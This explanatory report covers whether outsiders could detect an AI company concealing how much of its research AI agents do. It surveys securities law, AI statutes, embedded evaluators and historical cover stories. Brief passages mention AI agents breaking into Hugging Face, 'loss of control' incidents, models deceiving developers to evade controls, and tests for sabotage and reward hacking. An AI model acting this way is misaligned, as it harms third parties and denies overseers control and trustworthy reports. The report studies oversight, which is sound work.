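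Renting computers from other companies creates a security problem. SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so a company that runs its best internal model on their chips is trusting a rival with its most valuable secret. The rival can also learn how quickly the company is growing. A company convinced that its internal model would decide the AI race might move it to the few sites where it had most control. Outsiders might notice if security at those sites became unusually strict, though the company could truthfully say it was guarding against spies.

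A company that moved its agents to a rented site might soon have to move them again. SpaceX can end Anthropic's contracts with 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027, and it told the regulator that it could use the capacity for its own models.

Renting also means that more people know about the compute. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), Anthropic's suppliers announced a $63 billion deal on 26 October. Under the deal, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the debt, so its shareholders need to know about it. An earlier company with a similar setup owes about $35 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors pieced together its finances from the filings of four other companies.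 These arrangements keep debt off Anthropic's balance sheet but create more documents that mention it.

Grimes's leak formula gives a rough idea of the added risk. At his highest leak rate, adding 1,000 bankers, lawyers and suppliers to 500 people who already knew a secret would raise the chance of a leak within a year from about 11% to about 26%. But most of the bankers, lawyers and suppliers know only how many chips the company is getting, when they will arrive and who pays if the company can't. They could leak the size of a contract, as Bloomberg's source did in effect, without knowing what the chips would run.

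Network engineers at the company that owns the computers could notice that a block of chips was busy day and night while receiving hardly any customer traffic, although a long series of experiments by human researchers might look the same. The engineers have probably signed confidentiality agreements with their employer, and California's whistleblower protections for AI staff may not cover them.

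## What law, auditors and outside evaluators bring into the open

Outsiders know what Anthropic first agreed to pay for its chips in Memphis because SpaceX described the deal to investors as it prepared to sell shares. AI companies have other duties to disclose, and since September 2026 they have added voluntary promises. These differ in who must disclose, to whom, how often, and in the consequences of a false statement. Hardly any of them cover how much of a company's research AI is doing.

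### Silence and half-truths

US securities law doesn't make companies tell investors everything they might want to know. Its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about material facts, meaning facts a reasonable investor would consider important. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes something the company said misleading. An investor who sues must also show that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

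In 2024 the Supreme Court decided, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, whether a company can commit fraud by saying nothing. Macquarie rented out storage tanks, many of them for a high-sulphur fuel oil, and hadn't discussed an international rule that would shrink the market for that oil from 2020. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie's silence was fraud because the securities regulator requires companies to describe known trends of this kind.

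The Court unanimously disagreed. A company that says nothing about a subject commits a "pure omission", which doesn't breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on, even if some other rule required the company to speak. A half-truth does breach it. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The regulator can still punish a company for breaking the disclosure requirement itself.

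If AI agents run 90% of a company's experiments and the company never discusses how it does research, investors can't sue it under this part of the rule. But if it says its scientists run their experiments "with the help of AI tools", investors might have a case, because a reasonable reader would think people did most of the work.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a harder example. In it, Anthropic expressed more confidence that the speed-up was below 2 than it did in private. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public wording. Anyone who sued over that wording would have to show that investors cared about the difference between "less than two" and "about two".

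A company can also commit fraud by hiding good news. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company denied that it was holding merger talks and then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued because they had missed the higher price. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that merger talks can't matter to investors until the parties have agreed on a price and structure. It also noted that "no comment" generally counts as silence. A company that understated its research automation could face a similar claim from people who sold before the truth came out and the share price rose.

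### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus is subject to Section 11 of the Securities Act, which is stricter than Rule 10b-5. Buyers can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement or a half-truth, or leaves out a fact that the rules required. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive. Leaving out a required fact can therefore be unlawful in a prospectus even where it wouldn't breach Rule 10b-5.

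Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If a false statement in the prospectus came to light and the price fell to $63, buyers in the offering could claim up to $20 a share in damages, or $19.6 billion in total. The shares opened at $111.50, so the price would first have to fall below $83. A buyer also has to show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). That is hard for people who buy on the exchange once other shares are trading there. The Tech Portal reports that holders of about 3.6 billion existing Anthropic shares can sell before the main restrictions on selling end.

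None of these rules mention research automation. The closest is the rule in the Macquarie case, which requires a company to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue or income. Management decides, at least at first, which trends meet that test. But a company whose core business plan is AI that improves AI, as thezvi describes Anthropic's, would struggle to argue that a big change in how much research its AI did was immaterial.

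A listed company must also keep reporting. It normally files accounts every quarter and a longer report every year, and must disclose certain events, such as a change of auditor, within days. Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. If the report left out the figures on internal use of Claude that Anthropic gave in its prospectus, outsiders would notice.

Rule 10b-5 also covers executives' public remarks, but vaguer remarks are harder to sue over. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as necessary to be confident they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Courts tend to treat broad assurances like this as too general for investors to rely on. A specific number, such as the share of research that Claude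 leads, is much easier to prove false.

Shareholders can't easily use their votes to force Anthropic to disclose more about research automation. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. An investor who wants more information can ask the company for it, sue, or sell their shares.

OpenAI hasn't gone public. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in autumn 2026 that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027. By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, and OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Rule 10b-5 covers private share sales too, so OpenAI is barred from misleading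 those investors, but it has no duty to publish what it tells them.

### The AI laws

Laws written for AI companies mostly address catastrophic risk. The table compares the reporting duties they place on a large developer with those under securities law.

| Rule | What the company reports | To whom | How often | Largest penalty | Does it name research automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law, if listed | Accounts, known trends, risks to the business | The public | Quarterly and yearly | Investors' losses, fines, prison for wilful fraud | No |
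| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public | Framework reviewed yearly, report at each release | $1 million per violation | No |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation | No |
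| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | The public and a new state office | Similar to California, with incidents due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office | At release, with regular updates for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, as a capability to consider |

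California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring companies to disclose automated research. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks.

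A company whose agents did most of its research would have to consider what could go wrong, but it wouldn't have to say what share of the research they did. If it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was low, it could say so in the summary without describing the automation.

The public wouldn't see the summary either, because the act exempts it from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state must publish an annual report with companies' names removed, but it covers safety incidents, not internal use. Companies must publish a report on a new model when they make it available to others, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger one.

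SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what a large company says about following its own framework. If a company's framework promised extra security once AI doubled the pace of its research, falsely claiming to comply could break the law. However, the act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the roughly $7.7 million an hour that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026.

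New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee large developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor can examine records that officials reading a summary never see, but needs a standard to judge them by. If that standard is the company's own safety framework, the audit will cover research automation only as far as the framework does.

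An appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists abilities that companies should consider when looking for risks from the most capable models, including the ability to automate AI research and development. The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they are meeting the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. As with a benchmark, the AI Office can learn from this what a model could do, but not how much the company relies on the model for its research.

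The company sends its full reports to the AI Office and publishes summaries only when needed to address the risks. The report on a model is due when the company puts the model on the EU market, but the duties for a model used only inside a company are much less clear. The penalties are far higher than California's, and they also apply to giving the office incorrect or misleading information. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine based on that year's revenue could exceed $1 billion.

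The texts of the California and EU rules support Toner and colleagues' judgement that these rules do little to reveal research automation. Companies answer questions about dangers, and a regulator would have to work out from the answers how much of the research was automated. The later state laws change this only slightly, though audits and shorter deadlines may make the answers more reliable.

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more than routine reports do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records, and some may become public in court. Those records would probably reveal more about what OpenAI's agents did wrong than about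 how much research the agents did.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Voluntary promises may give outsiders a closer look. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force. It covers safety controls, so a company could honour it fully without letting anyone measure research automation.

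By December, the two companies had announced these arrangements, among others:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; may publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
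| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under negotiation |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
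| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest among outside evaluators. Its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

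OpenAI gives its assessors narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four agreements on 16 November. Depending on the project, they offer unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and they can speak freely only with staff the company has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

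The limits would matter a great deal for measuring research automation. Anthropic used Slack messages to calculate its R&D Automation Index, so an assessor without Slack access couldn't repeat the exercise at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let Apollo publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

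According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo considers its right to describe the limits of its work very important. If Apollo uses that right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, readers at least know that there was something to confirm.

None of the four OpenAI projects examines how much of the company's research AI is doing or how much faster that research has become. Apollo's study of internal use comes closest, but it looks for sabotage. thezvi adds that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that he had seen auditors bargaining over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

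Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its first six weeks as on-site work on OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce is due to do a follow-on assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI says would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which also raises doubts about independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is reassuring, but the prospect of being bought could give an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with a company.

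### What evaluators have found so far

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is still the best evidence outsiders have on research automation at any company. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work behind the estimate was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the METR report, while METR's embedded staff face only narrowly defined redactions. The next assessment could therefore reveal more, unless Anthropic defines its research methods as the information it needs to protect.

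Inside access let METR check an obvious rival explanation for Anthropic's faster progress, that the company was using more chips to train its models. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, The Indian Express reports. Outsiders couldn't have ruled out that explanation, because published accounts combine training, research and internal use in one total.

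How much a company redacts from an outside assessment seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their best internal models, to see whether AI agents inside the companies might work against them. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Anthropic redacted far more from METR's study of research automation at Anthropic. Redactions are likely to remain heaviest on this subject, because evidence showing how AI speeds up research is what rivals would most like to have.

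Evaluators have also checked Anthropic against a limit it set itself. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* explains that Anthropic has said it will take extra steps against theft, and monitor its own AI development more closely, by the time AI enables it to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August report said its models hadn't reached that point.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the report on acceleration, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. In May, METR had found that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it didn't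 account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

A threshold gives an outside evaluator a definite claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific claims by the developer. But a threshold expressed as a speed-up is hard to check when the measurement is uncertain. METR's range was 1.5 to 2.8, so the same evidence fits a company below the threshold and one well above it. On 5 November McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its own policy.

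### Proposals for better measurement

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and think outsiders could start with two that need only public sources: the number of researchers and the division of compute between uses. But the first is ambiguous, and the second is hard to estimate from outside.

The more revealing measures are inside the company. One is how researchers spend their time. If they used to write code for half the week and now spend most of it checking agents' work, automation has advanced even if nobody has lost a job. Another is how often staff use AI to make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. A third is a list of what AI systems may do without asking a person, which a company could keep fairly easily and an evaluator could compare with system settings. These measures also show whether people can still supervise the work. Chan and colleagues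 call the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the "oversight gap".

They recommend reading the measures together, because any one of them can mislead. A company that gives AI more high-stakes decisions may simply have better AI, but it is much more worrying if the number of defects in the AI's work is also rising. Outside groups could design common staff surveys and time-tracking software so that companies' figures can be compared.

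Besides the spending and compute figures, the authors want governments to collect confidential data on high-stakes decisions and on incidents in which AI systems subvert control. Current law covers only some of these incidents. SB 53 requires a report if, outside testing, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. None of the AI laws in the table requires companies to report any of the other data.

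In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, thinks the word "pace" is vague and suggests a conditional rule. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and people to safety research or to products for customers.

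Someone would have to measure whether a company had crossed the threshold, and existing data conflict. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, IFP notes, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR's work on unreleased models has since explained part of the conflict, but it covers only Anthropic.

The first two of IFP's 23 recommendations are that companies publicly share information about trends and risks in research automation, and that Congress require them to be transparent about how they manage the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. IFP also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, so that officials have the expertise to interpret the information they receive.

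Several other proposals depend less on what a company chooses to report. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor AI computing without the owner's cooperation, and government and industry would build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. A satellite can show that a building is drawing power, but this kind of verification could show whether its chips were serving customers or running research. IFP proposes prototypes, hardware test beds and prize competitions to develop the technology.

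## Three past cover stories and what exposed them

Until somebody builds a data centre whose use outsiders can verify, outsiders will have to judge an AI company's explanations much as people have judged those of other organisations. Three older cover stories, from a spy agency, a government and a car maker, were all exposed, so they are a biased sample, like Grimes's government scandals.

### The Glomar Explorer

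In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific with nuclear missiles and code equipment on board. The Soviet navy searched for it but couldn't find it. The Americans, whose underwater microphones had recorded the sinking, found the wreck about 1,560 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii, under more than three miles of water. The CIA decided to lift it.

The ship for the job would be too big to hide, at over 600 feet long with a derrick more than 24 storeys high, according to Marine Technology News' *A Project Called Azorian* (2025). In November 1970 the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as its owner. The CIA's cover story was that the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, would mine manganese nodules, which are lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed.

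Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet* quotes a 1974 memo in which officials explained the choice of cover. Deep-sea mining was so new that nobody knew how to judge whether a venture was credible. Hughes was rich and habitually secretive, and news about him often ranged "from the truth to utter fiction". Robarge (2012), in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, notes that his companies were also private, so they had no outside stockholders and no duties to the securities regulator.

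The CIA hid only the part that would have revealed the ship's purpose. Contractors used a roofed barge to assemble the giant claw that would grip the submarine. They then sank the barge beneath the ship so that the claw could pass into the hull unseen. Even some of the people working on the ship believed the cover story. Chuck Cannon, who worked on the hull design, was told that the ship was for mining, according to Randy Milgrom's *Submerged* (2020). To support the story, the CIA paid for research into the economics of seabed mining and held workshops through proxies, the marine science blog Southern Fried Science reports. The press then spread the story further. The Economist announced a race for the riches of the deep, and New Scientist reported that the ship could suck up 5,000 tons of ore a day.

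The Maritime Executive's *Howard Hughes and the Strange Legal History of the Ocean Floor* mentions that many questioned whether manganese could pay for such a ship. But a project that made little commercial sense was in character for Hughes, so these doubts didn't expose the cover story.

The Soviet Union had much better information. In late 1970 its naval attaché in Washington received an anonymous letter warning that the CIA was hunting for a submarine lost in March 1968. When the Glomar Explorer began work over the wreck in July 1974, two Soviet ships watched it for almost 14 days (Aid, Burr and Blanton, *Project Azorian*, 2010), and one came within 200 yards. The Soviets apparently concluded that the Americans were looking for oil, and the ships left without interfering.

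Soviet officials ignored the letter because they thought the lift was impossible. That was reasonable, since the deepest previous salvage of a ship had been from 245 feet and the CIA itself first put the chance of success at 10%. Suppose Soviet analysts had put the chance of such an attempt at 1%, and an anonymous letter was ten times as likely if the story was true as if it was false. The letter would have raised their estimate only to about 9%. The ship's position would have settled the matter, because it spent weeks in plain view directly above the wreck. But the Soviets had never found the wreck, so they didn't know what the position meant.

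Some of the claw's arms broke during the lift, and most of the submarine fell back to the seabed. The CIA planned to return the next summer.

A burglary led to the exposure of the cover story. On 5 June 1974, shortly before the ship sailed, thieves broke into the offices of one of Hughes's companies, and afterwards a memo describing the project was missing. Months later a go-between offered to sell back stolen papers for $500,000. The CIA told the FBI that the memo might be among them, the FBI told the Los Angeles police, and the police told the go-between. In February 1975 the Los Angeles Times published a garbled version, with the operation in the wrong ocean, based on talk among local police. The columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the full story on 18 March. Robarge adds that the memo had apparently never left the building. A security guard had found it and later destroyed it, so the secret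 got out through the effort to recover the memo.

The cover had lasted a little over four years. The crew kept quiet to the end. Reporters tried to buy information from them in the bars of Long Beach, but a CIA official told a White House committee that none of the crew had sold any, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of June 1975. But somebody had talked. Seymour Hersh of the New York Times had been on the story since at least January 1974, six months before the ship reached the wreck, and the CIA's director, William Colby, had asked him to hold it back.

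Estimates of the project's cost run from $350 million to $800 million, and nobody has separated the cost of the cover from the cost of the ship. The cover also led to a tax bill, because Los Angeles County treated the ship as private property, valued it at $40 million or more and wanted over $1.2 million in tax. Officials thought they might have to admit that the government owned the ship.

The US government kept the operation secret even after exposure ended it. According to Unredacted (2012), Defence Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story, but Colby argued that doing so would force Moscow to respond, and his view prevailed. The Soviet navy stationed a tug over the wreck, and the White House cancelled the second attempt. When a journalist asked for documents, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that they existed. This reply, now known as a "Glomar response",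 reveals nothing because it is the same whether or not the documents exist.

Outsiders therefore learned of the secret project, but for decades they couldn't establish how well it had gone. Some newspapers reported that the ship had raised the whole submarine. In 1981 a federal court observed that the CIA either still had something to hide or wanted to keep adversaries from learning that it had nothing to hide (Bennett 2024, *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*). A leak about research automation could likewise leave outsiders sure that a hidden programme exists but unable to say how far it has got.

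### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet industrial city of about 1.2 million people. Soviet authorities said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. Anthrax did occur naturally in the region's livestock, and people do catch it from meat.

American officials doubted the story from early 1980, after rumours reached the émigré press. They suspected that anthrax spores had escaped into the air from the city's military microbiology laboratory, which would have pointed to a breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet government denied this, and in 1988 it sent senior doctors to the United States with a detailed account of contaminated animal feed and illegally sold meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, found their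 account plausible.

To keep the cover story plausible, the KGB confiscated hospital records. But two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1993 they and their colleagues published the results for 42 victims. Damaged lymph nodes in the chest showed that the victims had breathed in the spores, whereas anthrax from infected meat usually attacks the gut.

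Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had already said in May 1992 that the military caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened. But he gave no details of the accident, and as a new president he had some reason to blame the old regime, so independent proof was still useful.

Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 to look for it, and published their findings in *Science* in 1994. They started from an official list of 68 people who had died, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists, the pathologists' notes and interviews with survivors and bereaved families. This gave them 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They then asked where each person had lived and worked in the first week of April and marked the places on a map.

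Most of the victims lived, worked or attended daytime army reserve classes in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, which ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that on Monday 2 April the wind had blown from the north along that line. The first patients fell ill two days later.

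Tainted meat would be very unlikely to produce a straight line of human and animal cases that began at a military laboratory and followed the wind direction on one day, though it could explain a cluster of cases, for instance if one factory canteen had served it. The researchers estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

The official story lasted 13 years, although foreign governments disbelieved it for 12 of them. American officials cited Sverdlovsk for years as a reason to doubt the Soviet Union's word on arms control. The story may also have misled the people at risk, because posters in the city warned them about meat but not about the air.

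### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as economical and clean. The cars passed the official emissions tests, which took place in laboratories under standard conditions. On the road they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, because their software reduced the pollution controls in normal driving.

The tests that exposed the company were meant to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected the American models to be good evidence of this. It paid West Virginia University about $50,000 to test three cars with portable instruments that measured the exhaust while the car was moving. One car travelled about 2,400 miles during the tests.

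The university published the results in May 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when Californian officials tested them in a laboratory. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on real roads.

Even so, the results didn't prove deception, because a fault in the pollution controls might have had the same effect. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and in December 2014 it offered to recall about 500,000 cars to fix the problem. The repairs gave regulators a way to test that explanation. Californian officials examined repaired cars in May 2015 and found that emissions were still far too high on the road.

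The regulators then said they wouldn't approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. In August 2015 an employee told Californian officials, against instructions from superiors, that the cars behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted this on 3 September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made it public on 18 September.

Volkswagen had sold the cars for about seven years, and its claim of technical problems had lasted less than 16 months. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen's shares lost almost a fifth of their value on the next trading day, its chief executive resigned that week, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion. In its guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that about 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents when they saw the investigation coming, but prosecutors still had enough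 evidence to convict.

### How the stories ended

The three stories took very different lengths of time to attract a serious public challenge, and then to fall.

| | Glomar Explorer | Sverdlovsk | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | A huge ship | Dozens of deaths | Cars that anyone could buy |
| Innocent explanation | Deep-sea mining | Infected meat | Technical faults and unusual driving conditions |
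| Time before a serious public challenge | Over 4 years | Under 1 year | Nearly 6 years |
| Time from the challenge to the end of the story | 6 weeks | 12 years | Under 16 months |
| What started the collapse | A missing document and a police rumour | Political change | Road tests by a university |
| What settled the facts | Participants' accounts and declassified records, decades later | Autopsy samples, interviews and a map | Repeat tests and an employee's admission |

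How long a cover story lasted once challenged depended more on what its challengers could do than on how good their evidence was. Volkswagen's regulators could stop it from selling cars. The Soviet navy could ruin the second Glomar mission by parking a tug at the site, whether or not Washington confirmed anything. In 1980, American officials were right about Sverdlovsk but could not enter the city. The Soviet government lost little by repeating its story, which lasted until that government collapsed.

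A plausible, ordinary purpose was the best protection until someone challenged the story. The Glomar Explorer avoided suspicion for years because people thought they knew what the ship was for, and Volkswagen needed no explanation while its cars passed the official tests. But the Soviet authorities had to explain a sudden event, and doubts followed within months.

Insiders mattered in all three cases, but they did not always speak out early. Abramova and Grinberg waited more than a decade to publish what they had saved, and the Volkswagen employee spoke when regulators already had the measurements and were pressing for an answer. Insiders have less to fear and are easier to believe once outsiders have their own evidence. The anonymous letter of 1970 had no outside evidence to support it and changed nothing.

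### How far an AI company resembles them

Like the Glomar Explorer, a data centre is too big to hide and has an ordinary use. The CIA let everyone see the ship but hid the claw. At an AI company, the equivalent of the claw is the work the chips are doing, which satellites can't see.

An AI company's ordinary purpose is also more convincing than Hughes's, because it is real. Hughes's mining venture would eventually have had to produce some ore, whereas an AI company serves customers who pay it billions of dollars, so its explanation for owning so many chips remains plausible over time.

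Disbelief protected the Glomar Explorer, and it could protect an AI company too. But a company that stopped disclosing how much of its research AI does would have more trouble today than the CIA did in passing off the truth as fantasy. A warning that AI was doing nearly all of a company's research would once have sounded as unlikely as lifting a submarine from three miles down. It sounds less unlikely now that Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their models do.

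Ownership also gives outsiders an advantage they lacked with the CIA. The CIA picked Hughes partly because he answered to no shareholders, while Anthropic is publicly listed and OpenAI plans to be. The CIA could also hide the source of the money by paying through intermediaries, but Anthropic's suppliers have to account for large customers.

The comparison works less well for physical evidence. Less than a gram of spores left graves, tissue samples and dead livestock that researchers could still map 13 years later. Research agents leave mostly logs, which the company keeps and can delete. They leave evidence outside the company if they break into somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

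Volkswagen's critics also had the advantage that its cars were on sale, so the university could test them without asking the company. Outsiders can test a released AI model in the same way, but not an internal one, which METR could study only with Anthropic's permission. The nearest equivalent to a portable exhaust meter would be a device that measured what a company's chips were doing without relying on the company's own records, and no such device is in general use yet.

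The most serious difference is speed, if the critical period lasts only a few months, as the forum essay supposes. No government or regulator publicly challenged any of these stories in its first six months. The quickest official investigation took more than a year from the first published measurements, even though the company depended on the regulator's approval. At that pace, a regulator that became suspicious on the first day of a six-month speed-up would get the company's admission about nine months after the speed-up ended.

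The prospect of eventual exposure could still deter a company that expects to be punished. Volkswagen ended up paying many times what honest engineering would probably have cost, and AI companies keep records, such as invoices and code histories, that investigators could use to reconstruct what happened. But a company's leaders might think that winning the AI race would make them too powerful to punish, or that the lead was worth any fine, in which case the threat of later penalties would do little to restrain them.
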